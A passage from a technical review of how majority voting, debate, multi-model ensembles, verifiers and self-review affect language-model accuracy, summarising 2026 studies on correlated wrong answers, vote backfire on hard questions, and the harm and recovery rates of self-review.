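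Confidence signals can reverse direction when reasoning is turned on. In the trained combination for Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer's tokens counted in the answer's favour with reasoning off and against it with reasoning on. Althoubi attributes this to the chain of thought settling the answer before the model writes it down. The probability then reflects how firmly the reasoning fixed the answer rather than how likely the answer is to be right. The reversal did not occur at 32B.

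### How much a fixed preference explains

Zhang and colleagues' simulation of GPQA votes showed that a fixed preference for one wrong answer can account for most of the agreement among wrong votes. They also ran this null model on AIME and compared it with a simpler one and a more realistic one. The table shows how much of the agreement among the real wrong votes by OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models each null model reproduced.

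| What the simulation assumes | Agreement reproduced, GPQA | Agreement reproduced, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| The model's real accuracy on each question, with errors spread evenly | 43–55% | 34–44% |
| The model's real preferences among wrong answers to each question | 81–93% | 59–78% |
| Preferences that also vary from one run to the next | 85–101% | 140–210% |

For gpt-4.1 on GPQA, wrong votes had an average agreement of about 87%. Evenly spread errors would give a little under 40%, and fixed preferences would give 79%. Zhang and colleagues estimated the preferences for each vote from other runs on the same question, so that no vote was used to predict itself.

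On AIME, fixed preferences leave a fifth to two-fifths of the agreement unexplained. The most likely reason is that Ding's participants each wrote their own prompt, and the model's most common answer can change with the prompt. If half the prompts always produced 12 and the other half always produced 18, every vote would be unanimous, but preferences pooled over all the prompts would be split 50/50 and predict about 50% agreement.

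The real votes support this reading. For gpt-4.1-mini on AIME, two votes on the same question had different winners 82% of the time, and 78% of the time even when one of them had at least 84% agreement. The third simulation, which lets preferences vary between runs, produces more agreement than the real votes had. Such variation could therefore account for the gap, but the simulation doesn't show how much of the gap is due to it.

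Zhang and colleagues sampled five open models, with up to 122 billion parameters, under one prompt and found no such gap. Fixed preferences reproduced 100% to 106% of the agreement in all ten combinations of model and test. The excess over 100% comes from estimating each preference from only three other runs, and the same excess appeared in artificial data in which preferences were the only cause of agreement. Low accuracy doesn't explain the difference from OpenAI's models, because the largest open model got 22% of its AIME samples right, within the 12% to 38% range of the gpt-4.1 family. But the models and the sampling procedure both differed, so the comparison can't prove that the prompts were responsible.

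### Where the preference could come from

These simulations assume the preference and do not model its cause. The cause could be errors in the training text, a shortcut in reading the question, the layout of the options, or later training that narrows the range of answers.

If a model's error comes from a common misconception in its training text, the model should repeat it however the question is phrased, and other models trained on similar text should share it. Some errors fit this pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six science problems on which four models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. Two were grading mistakes, and in the other four the models went wrong for the same reason. In one of those four, every model gave an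 energy per mole where the key gave it per gram, which looks more like a shared convention than a misconception.

Misconceptions common to all models can't explain most repeated errors, though, at least on the short factual questions that Tan and colleagues used. A second model seldom shared the first one's self-consistent errors on those questions. The training text can't explain Althoubi's result by itself either, since it was the same in both modes, but it may still be the source of the wrong answer that the reasoning converges on.

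If a model takes a shortcut by answering a familiar question that resembles the one it was given, its error should depend on details of the wording and disappear in close variants, whereas a missing skill should affect all the variants. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google in *Humanity's First Exam*, using 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four variants. They ran each question six times on 18 models. Among the 12 most reliable models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on only one variant, and the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs.

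That pattern shows that errors often depend on the particular prompt, but a shortcut is only one possible reason. A language model classified 8% of the wrong answers as solving the well-known version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise, and 73% as misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects that partly hide one another. A model that misreads a picture the same way each time will repeat its wrong answer even if it has no misconception and takes no shortcut.

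A preference for an option's position should raise agreement only on multiple-choice questions, and shuffling the options should remove the effect. Ding's shuffling test shows that this preference contributes to agreement, but it can't be the whole cause, because Althoubi's index also rose on three tests without options. Althoubi argues that position can't explain the rise on multiple-choice tests either, since the weights and the options were the same in both modes. That slightly overstates the case, because the preference could have a stronger effect in one mode than in the other. Shuffling the options in both modes would show whether it does.

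A model may repeat an answer that it wouldn't keep if it finished reasoning. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) interrupted a 7B model's chains of thought several times to ask for an answer. In 134 cases, the interim answers agreed but were wrong. Two readers judged that the model had settled on the wrong value in 24.6% of these cases and had not yet reached a conclusion in 56.7%. They attributed the rest to the format of the question. Asking for an answer early can therefore produce a stable placeholder. The proportions don't carry over to votes over complete responses, because these answers came from single, interrupted chains.

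### Training that narrows the range of answers

Developers now train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes whatever led to a right answer more likely. If this narrows the answer distribution, the model's repeated answers to a question should become more uniform as training continues, including on questions it gets wrong.

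Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *BODHI*, tested whether the narrowing affects ideas as well as wording. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems, divided them into steps, and merged steps with the same meaning to form a tree for each problem, which forks where correct solutions diverge. At 200 of these forks, they had models write 128 continuations each. They compared models trained only to imitate a stronger model's solutions with the same models after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct next steps by an average of 2.3 for Qwen3-8B and 8.0 for Gemma-3-12B.

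In a maze experiment, reinforcement learning made a Qwen3-8B model better at avoiding walls but less likely to try alternative routes. Unaided, the model solved 7.6% of the mazes after training on example solutions and 13.0% after reinforcement learning was added. When software blocked every move into a wall, the version trained only on examples did better, solving 62.6% against 39.2%. Reinforcement learning also helped on maths problems, where models trained with it were 4 to 29 percentage points more likely to recover from a misleading step that the researchers had inserted.

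However, Saha and colleagues built their trees only from correct solutions, so their maths results don't show that wrong answers converge. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that diversity scores fell on all six of its maths tests after reinforcement learning, but it doesn't relate them to repeated errors. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) points out that such scores also don't distinguish between two failures, never starting on a valid approach and starting on one but going wrong later. It separates them by fixing the opening of a solution and having the model write the rest.

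Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, come closest to a direct test. They gave four small models reinforcement learning on 2,000 maths problems and compared votes of 160 samples before and after, averaged over five tests and three training runs:

| Model | Change in single-sample accuracy | Vote before | Vote after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +7.3 points | 51.3% | 51.6% |
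| Qwen2.5-3B | +1.0 | 63.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.7 | 69.5% | 67.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +9.7 | 55.6% | 51.5% |

Single samples improved for all four models, but the vote got worse for three of them. The result for any one model is uncertain because the training runs varied widely. For Qwen2.5-3B, the standard deviation across runs was 5.1 points, which is larger than the drop in its voting result.

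The correlation between samples' errors also rose steadily during training, from 0.28 to 0.46 for the Llama model. This correlation measures whether two samples go wrong on the same questions, but not whether they give the same wrong answer, so it is weaker evidence of convergence than the collision index would be. The lost votes are stronger evidence, because when single samples improve, the vote can get worse only if wrong answers win on more questions.

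Williams and colleagues also divided the same training among 2 to 16 copies of each model, gave each copy its own share of the problems, and pooled the copies' votes. The pooled vote beat the fully trained single model in all 16 comparisons, by 0.8 to 6.3 points. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to damage a vote; the damage seems to come from concentrating all the training in one model. Part of the advantage comes from training each copy less. A single model whose training stopped at the same point as the copies' beat the pooled vote in 5 of the 16 comparisons and tied it in one.

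They also tested discarding low-confidence samples before voting, a remedy that Althoubi had left out. This added about half a point to the vote of the untrained models and almost nothing to that of the fully trained ones.

Post-training therefore has the best experimental support as a cause of narrowing, but a difference in weights can't explain Althoubi's result, because both modes used the same weights. Training may still have shaped the two modes differently, so switching between them doesn't fully separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training.

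### Whether this holds for the strongest models of late 2026

A customer can't repeat Althoubi's test on a model like Claude Opus 5.5, whose thinking is always on. If a hosted model has a switch for thinking, the switch may not work. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tried one, and according to Althoubi the provider accepted the setting but ignored it. The two Qwen3 sizes are also too few to establish a trend. The rise in the collision index was larger at 32B than at 8B on four of the five tests, but the danger zone also shrank by a larger factor at 32B on all five.

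Current models do often fail the same question again and again. These figures, calculated from Kelly and colleagues' results, show how often a model failed in a single run and how often it failed in all of four runs:

| Model | Failed in one run | Failed in all of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% |
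| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% |

Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures persisted, so asking it again would have corrected almost none of them. However, it failed only about a dozen questions, and Kelly and colleagues had chosen the questions because some earlier model had failed them. The table does not clearly show that persistence increases with ability, since a smaller share of failures persisted for GPT-6.2 Sol than for Claude Fable 5.2.

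More reasoning also seems to reduce the number of errors in Gemini 4 Carbon, at least for text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of maths and symbol-handling groups with every answer right rose from 55.1% to 97.5%. For image questions, it rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%.

A model can fail a question on every run without giving the same wrong answer each time. A model that miscounts keys on a ring, for example, could answer six in one run and eight in the next. Kelly and colleagues don't report how often the wrong answers matched, but their six runs per question are enough to calculate a collision index. The closest evidence so far on a recent commercial model is Ding's small test of Claude Opus 4.7.

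## When more votes leave accuracy unchanged or lower it

If a model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question but occasionally gets it right, a single sample has some chance of being correct. A majority vote over many samples will almost always return the wrong answer, so voting is less accurate than a single sample on that question.

Average accuracy across a test can hide questions on which more votes lower accuracy. Suppose a test has ten questions. On six of them, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.2 and some wrong answer more often. On the other four, it gives the right answer with probability 0.6.

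| | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|
| Six hard questions | 20% | 0% |
| Four easier questions | 60% | 100% |
| All ten | 36% | 40% |

Average accuracy rises by 4 percentage points even though it falls on six of the ten questions, because each of the six hard questions loses only 20 points while each of the four easier ones gains 40. In general, if a model gives the right answer with probability p, a vote over many samples raises accuracy on that question by 1 − p when the right answer is the most likely one and lowers it by p when it isn't.

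### How often votes backfire on hard science questions

Utkarsh Bahuguna counted such cases in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, using all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7:

| Model | One sample | Vote of 64 | Questions that got worse | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.2% | 36.9% | 56.6% | 49.5–63.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 31.3% | 65.7% | 59.1–71.7% |

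Voting raised both averages slightly but lowered accuracy on most questions. The largest drop was 47 points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

High backfire rates are expected when a model is often wrong, because a vote backfires whenever it settles on a wrong answer, unless the model never gives the right one. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, so its backfire rate of 57% mostly reflects its error rate. Llama is also often wrong, scoring barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

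The study was pre-registered, which guards against presenting a chance pattern as a prediction. Bahuguna explored 47 questions, wrote down four predictions with numerical thresholds, and then tested them on a set of 151 questions, which turned out to include three of the original 47. All four predictions held. The main one was that votes would backfire on at least 33% of questions, and the rates were 60.3% and 65.6%. That was a low threshold, because the exploratory rates were already about 45% and 66%. Qwen's average accuracy on the 151 questions was 31.8% with one sample and with 64.

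Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in Ding's GPQA data. Voting raised the overall accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models by 1 to 3 points. On groups of hard questions, it lowered accuracy by 9 points for gpt-4.1-nano and by 5 for gpt-4.1-mini with a chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions into these groups by the model's accuracy in the same data, so some loss in the hardest group was almost inevitable.

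It is still unclear how common backfire is in reasoning models. Bahuguna tried three reasoning models on hosted services, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering. In Althoubi's tests, reasoning reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples are right, so backfire should be rarer in these models.

### Three attempts to predict which questions to vote on

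Someone who knew which questions voting would hurt could take a single sample on those and vote on the rest. In the ten-question example, that would score 52%, compared with 40% for voting on every question. A hypothetical selector that uses the answer key to make this choice is called an oracle, and its score is the upper limit for any real method of choosing.

Bahuguna's oracle, which used the best vote size from 1 to 64 for each question, reached 48.6% accuracy for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, 14 and 17 points above a single sample. These ceilings are too high because the same samples were used both to choose the vote size and to score it. After further checks, Bahuguna estimated the reachable gain at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

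A gate is a rule for approximating the oracle's choice without the answer key. The first gate drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it took a vote of 64 samples. It scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, within about 0.1 percentage points of always voting with 64. It used fewer samples, averaging 40 per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama. None of 22 variants did meaningfully better.

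Bahuguna doesn't explain this failure, but it seems to follow partly from the design, because both branches return a vote. When six of eight samples agree, their answer is usually the one that 64 samples would have picked, so the gate reproduces the full vote, including the cases where voting backfires. Preventing backfire would require a branch that returns a single sample. Llama's lower accuracy at high agreement explains little, because the gap (28.6% of 35 questions against 30.4% of 79) is less than one question.

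The second gate used token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It averaged the entropy over four complete responses and returned their most common answer if the average was low. But only one of the roughly 600 tokens in a response was the answer. The average entropy was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so the gate was measuring the entropy of the rest of the response. The gate only matched the full vote, even though Bahuguna chose its threshold on the same questions used to score it.

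The third signal was the answer-token margin, the gap in log-probability between the letter the model chose and the most likely other letter. Bahuguna measured it in Qwen but did not build a gate with it. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority answer to their question, the median margin was equivalent to odds of more than 700 million to one. The text before the letter apparently determines which letter the model writes.

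The margin is still slightly informative across questions. It exceeded 10 (odds of about 22,000 to one) in 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. But among samples for the same question, right answers had no detectable advantage, with a difference of −1.4 points and an interval from −5.0 to +2.2. So the margin doesn't help choose between conflicting answers to one question, at least in this simple comparison. A planned repeat on a second model failed because 29% of its responses hit the length limit.

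In the paper's first version, Bahuguna attributed the failure of both gates to confidence not tracking correctness, but he has since withdrawn that as a general explanation. In the latest version, he also marks three results on estimating the best number of samples as unsupported, because they held under only 8, 14 and 14 of 20 random seeds. The intervals for the agreement gate are too wide to support strong conclusions. For Qwen, its estimated share of the oracle's advantage over a 64-sample vote was 0.8%, with an interval from −89% to +68%. The backfire count is much firmer, varying only between 109 and 113 of the 198 questions for Qwen under different ways of breaking ties.

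### Five voting rules without a verifier

A different way of counting the votes might find right answers that a plain majority misses. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five rules on yes-or-no questions. They used five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures. The rules were:

- a plain majority vote;
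- the answer given with the highest stated confidence;
- a vote weighted by stated confidence, which also failed to beat plain voting in Althoubi's tests;
- a vote weighted by how popular each response predicted its answer would be;
- the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer with more votes than the voters predicted.

The last rule comes from research on human crowds. Suppose 80% of a crowd believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and 20% knows that it is Harrisburg. The believers expect 95% of people to say Philadelphia. The others know that this is a common mistake and expect 80%. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for Harrisburg. Harrisburg gets 20% of the votes, more than predicted, so the rule picks it. This works only if some voters know the truth and expect the majority to be wrong.

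The questions came from four sources: BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (whether a described situation makes sense), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and a new set of forecasts about events after the models' training. For the largest model, Qwen3-235B, accuracy in percent at a temperature of 1.0 was:

| Rule | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Humanity's Last Exam | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 69.9 | 75.6 | 21.4 | 51.8 |
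| Majority | 69.9 | 77.1 | 20.2 | 52.1 |
| Highest confidence | 68.7 | 72.9 | 14.6 | 55.2 |
| Weighted by confidence | 71.2 | 72.2 | 14.6 | 53.8 |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 66.9 | 69.0 | 22.8 | 48.9 |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.1 | 75.3 | 25.4 | 52.0 |

No rule gave a consistent gain for this model or the others, and pooling all five models did not produce a consistent winner. But the study could have missed small gains because it used 100 questions per set, and only 35 from Humanity's Last Exam, which leaves margins of error of around 8 points or more either way.

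Some of the losses look too large to be caused by voting. On Com2Sense, gpt-oss-120B was right in 65.0% of single samples but only 41.2% of votes. Voting could cause that drop only if the model split almost evenly on most of the questions it lost, and such close splits would often flip between the two temperatures. But the winning answer changed in only 1.5% of cases on that test. The handling of unreadable answers may have contributed to the drop.

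The results for the surprisingly popular rule on Humanity's Last Exam are also unclear. An appendix describes large gains, but the main text reports that the opposite of the rule's choice was right 80% of the time, which would mean the rule was right about 20% of the time. For individual models, the rule's accuracy was between 8% and 29%, close to that of a single sample from the same model. All of these scores are far below the 50% expected from random guessing, partly because the exam's makers had kept questions that leading models of the time got wrong.

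Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the lack of gains to errors shared across samples and models. To test whether shared knowledge was the only cause of these errors, they ran a control with 10,000 random 32-character strings, asking each model to choose A, B, C or D after reading each one. No answer was right, so models with nothing in common should have agreed only by chance. Several pairs agreed more often than that, with correlations as high as 0.35, and the pattern was similar at temperatures of 0 and 1.

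Shared knowledge can't explain that agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute it to biases in the models' weights, but a simple shared tendency, such as picking a letter that appears in the string, could also produce it. The control doesn't show how much of the models' agreement on real questions has the same origin.

### Whether other models restore independence

Different models give the same wrong answer much more often than they would if their errors were independent. In a 2025 study of more than 350 models on multiple-choice tests, Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If the models chose independently among three equally attractive wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time.

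One way to express the overlap is to convert correlated votes into independent ones. If N votes have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models graded the same items with an average correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such item. As N grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6 votes.

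The formula describes how much the vote count varies but can't predict which answer wins. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that samples from one model are correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one can win despite a high correlation.

Choosing models from different companies lowers the correlation somewhat. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out what that is worth when two models check the same claims. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept it with probability

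p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If the correlation between their errors is 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims, and if it is 0.26, both accept 8.2%. If the partner with the lower correlation accepts 25% of false claims instead of 20%, the shared error rate rises to 9.5%.

In measurements on 15 open models, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of classifier, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing an accurate partner matters more than choosing one from another family. The classifiers read the models' internal activations, and the results for written answers could differ.

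Gorbett and colleagues also describe how to catch some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about each claim and its opposite separately. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

A vote among different models is often less accurate than the best model in the group. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On hard questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best of the three, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

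Combining different models helps a little when they are about equally good. In Chen's comparison on hard questions, three different models of similar accuracy beat three samples from the best one by 2.7 points on average. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests and more right answers on nine, but the gains were typically around one question in a hundred.

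A user who already knows which model is best may therefore gain nothing from polling the others. Ma and Zhang let a second model overrule the first model's majority vote. This could improve a weaker model but had no demonstrated advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

### What debate adds

In a debate, several copies of a model, or several models, first answer separately. Each then receives the others' answers and answers again, usually for a few rounds, and a majority vote decides the final answer. Debate is meant to move the other models toward an answer backed by a good argument.

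*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a plain vote on their first answers, using seven tests. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 62.0% for a single copy, 72.4% for the vote and 69.9% for the best of nine debate formats. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 72.1%, 76.9% and 73.8%. Nearly all of Qwen's gap between voting and debate came from one arithmetic test, and the two methods roughly tied on the other six.

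They also offer a mathematical reason. Suppose an agent's belief in the right answer is a share p of a total weight A, and each peer's answer adds one unit of weight to that answer. If its n peers each give the right answer with probability p, the agent's expected belief after the round is

(Ap + np) / (A + n) = p.

On average, the belief doesn't change if agents give right and wrong answers the same weight. An individual debate can still drift towards either answer, since an early majority attracts more support.

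This drift can be harmful if most of the group starts out wrong. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% to 32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Using 24 agents instead of 6 made no difference. Groups of different models scored 60% to 66%, below their best member's 71% to 77%, and a correct minority usually lost, although there were few such cases.

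In Hu's main experiments on how single models respond to their peers, the model saw only how many peers chose each option, not their arguments. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts because heat moves from the hand to the ice, but switched to the reverse after learning that three peers had chosen it. A model can't tell from a count alone whether the majority is better informed or mistaken.

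Debate has a better chance when agents see each other's reasoning and can check it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide its effect into three parts:

- It gains the questions on which someone had the right answer, the vote missed it and the debate recovers it.
- It gains the questions on which nobody had the right answer at first and the debate finds it.
- It loses the questions that the vote had right and the debate spoils.

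Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, and on another 15 the right answer is in the minority. If debate after the vote corrects 40% of those 15 but changes 5% of the 70 to wrong answers, it gains 6 questions and loses 3.5. If it changes 10% of the 70, it loses 7, and the vote alone is more accurate.

Zhao and colleagues found a real but narrow exception to the claim that debate adds nothing. With Qwen3-4B, debate averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight question sets, compared with 71.6% for a vote of 20 samples. But most of that advantage came from one set of 60 questions on moral scenarios, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, the average gain was 0.8 points. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller and older model, showed little gain from debate.

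### Why extra samples help when a verifier exists

A verifier, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker, removes the need for the right answer to be popular. One right candidate is enough, however many wrong ones surround it. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of n samples is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At p = 0.2, at least one of 20 samples is right 98.8% of the time. In the ten-question example, a perfect verifier with 20 samples per question would score about 99%, while voting with unlimited samples scores 40%.

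The gains that Wang and colleagues reported on school maths in 2022 came from voting alone, with the answer key used only to score the results. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that combining samples succeeds in mathematics because verifiers can filter out wrong answers. Voting works without a verifier wherever the most common answer is right, and a verifier matters for the remaining questions.

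Even a perfect verifier can't help if every candidate is wrong. Chen measured how often that happens when the candidates come from many models:

| Test | Models | Best single model | At least one model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 84.6% | 100% |

The last column shows the highest accuracy a perfect verifier could achieve with one answer from each model. The 100% on GPQA is misleading, because with only four options some model will often pick the right one by luck. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, there were 10 questions out of 79 that every model got wrong, compared with none in the multiple-choice version.

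Real verifiers also make mistakes. A test suite may pass a program that fails on an untested input. If a verifier accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the first answer it accepts is right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, an accepted answer has an 83% chance of being right when a fifth of the samples are right, but only a 17% chance when one in a hundred is. Drawing more samples makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one answer, but it doesn't change these percentages.

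## What changes when a model reviews its own answer

Most questions people ask a language model have no verifier. Self-review is an easy substitute, in which the model checks its own answer without new outside information. The review may correct a mistake, but it may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

### The procedure and its variants

A basic self-review has four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
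2. The software builds a second prompt from the question, the first answer and an instruction to review it.
3. The model responds to this second prompt.
4. A rule decides which of the two answers the user gets.

With free revision, the model writes a new answer, which always replaces the old one. If the model is instead asked for a keep-or-change verdict, the first answer stands unless the model clearly decides against it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses the second method for arithmetic, instructing the model to act as a verifier rather than solve the problem again, and to keep its answer unless it can name a concrete contradiction.

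The rule in step 4 can matter as much as the model's judgement. When Olmo-3.1-32B reviewed its GSM8K answers, it scored 48.6% under the keep-or-change rule, but only 26.8% when Zhang directly scored the answers it wrote during the review. In another run, OLMo-3-7B got 533 of 1,319 problems right before review and the same 533 right afterward. The model voted to keep 869 of its answers, and the software kept another 432 by default.

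A model can also review its answer over several rounds, receiving its latest version each time, or review several samples at once. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, showing a model two of its own independent answers before it wrote a final one. This kind of review lets the model reject every answer it sees, whereas Universal Self-Consistency has it pick the most consistent one.

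Reasoning models also recheck their work within a single chain of thought while producing their first answer. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that about 85% to 95% of these rechecks confirmed the earlier reasoning. A separate review of that answer is in addition to these rechecks.

### How reviewing differs from asking again

When a model reviews its own answer, that answer is part of its input. If a user instead asks the question again in a new conversation, the model draws a new sample from the same answer distribution, unaffected by the first answer.

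A high rate of corrected errors does not prove that a model detected any of them, because answering again can also correct errors. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. If it answers again from scratch, it will correct 70% of its wrong answers, but it will also replace 30% of its right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy will stay at 70%.

Tao and colleagues made the comparison that this calls for. They ran five models ten times with review and ten times with a fresh second answer, on three tasks:

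- On MalAlgoQA, where the model matches an answer to a maths question with the reasoning behind it, review made no detectable difference for four models and cost Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.0 percentage points.
- On TISER, a test of reasoning about the order of events, review again made no detectable difference for four models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 1.8 points, a statistically significant improvement that the paper's text overlooks when it says there were none.
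- When the models had to guess a film rating from the text of a review, reviewing their guesses increased the mean squared error of all five, by 8% to 29%.

The prompt may have caused part of the drop in accuracy, because it presented the model's own answer as the work of "another annotator" and asked the model to agree or disagree. When Tao and colleagues repeated the film task with an instruction to revise only after finding a specific error, the models changed far fewer ratings. Their accuracy still fell, but by less.

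They conclude that self-review amounts to generating another answer under the influence of the first, because without outside information it cannot reduce uncertainty about the truth. This fits their results but is too strong as a general rule. The second pass adds computation, even if it adds no information, and for some problems checking a proposed answer is much easier than finding one.

### From four transitions to a change in accuracy

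An answer can be right or wrong before the review and right or wrong after it, which gives four possible transitions. These are the counts that Zhang reports for Llama-3.1-70B on 3,270 yes-or-no questions from BoolQ:

| | Right after review | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| **Right at first** | 2,762 | 159 |
| **Wrong at first** | 122 | 227 |

The harm rate is the share of right answers that review makes wrong, here 159 out of 2,921, or 5.4%. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that review corrects, here 122 out of 349, or 35.0%.

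Let A be the initial accuracy, R the recovery rate and H the harm rate. After the review, the right answers are those that survived it, A(1 − H), plus those it corrected, (1 − A)R. Subtracting the initial accuracy A leaves

change in accuracy = (1 − A)R − AH.

For Llama-3.1-70B, which started with 89.3% right, this is

0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054 = 0.037 − 0.048 = −0.011,

a loss of 1.1 points. The model corrected more than a third of its errors and spoiled only about one right answer in 18. It still lost accuracy, because it had eight times as many right answers to spoil as wrong ones to correct.

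Review leaves accuracy unchanged when the harm rate equals (1 − A)R/A, where A is the accuracy before review and R is the recovery rate. For this model that threshold is 122/2,921, or 4.2%, slightly below its actual harm rate of 5.4%, so review lowers its accuracy. The threshold falls as initial accuracy rises. With the same recovery rate, a model that starts at 60% gains from review if it changes fewer than 23% of its right answers to wrong ones, while a model that starts at 98% gains only if it changes fewer than 0.7%.

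### What review did to 29 open models

Zhang applied this accounting to 29 open-weight models on BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, a test in which the model judges whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. Some models lack results on some tests, which leaves 82 model-test combinations. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

The formula largely predicts the BoolQ result, since the models initially got 78% to 91% of answers right. Of the 20 losses, 12 were under one point.

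For a few combinations, Zhang gives all four transitions:

| Model and test | Before | After | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 35.0% | 19.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 86.1% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 40.1% | 3.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 87.6% | 20.7% | 1.4% |
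| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 88.2% | 35.0% | 5.4% |

Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points because it started with so few right answers, even though review changed 19.1% of them to wrong ones. Its recovery rate matched that of Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, but its harm rate was more than three times as high.

That low starting score is suspicious, however. PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the GSM8K problems in 2022, and even Qwen2.5-72B, a much stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, started at only 40.9% in Zhang's data. In the first pass, many models probably had too little room to reason or were asked for the answer straight away. If so, part of the 25.5 points came from a second chance to work the problem out and is little evidence of the model's ability to check an answer.

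Some of the losses look just as odd. Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the model must have changed many correct answers to wrong ones or written many responses that the software couldn't read.

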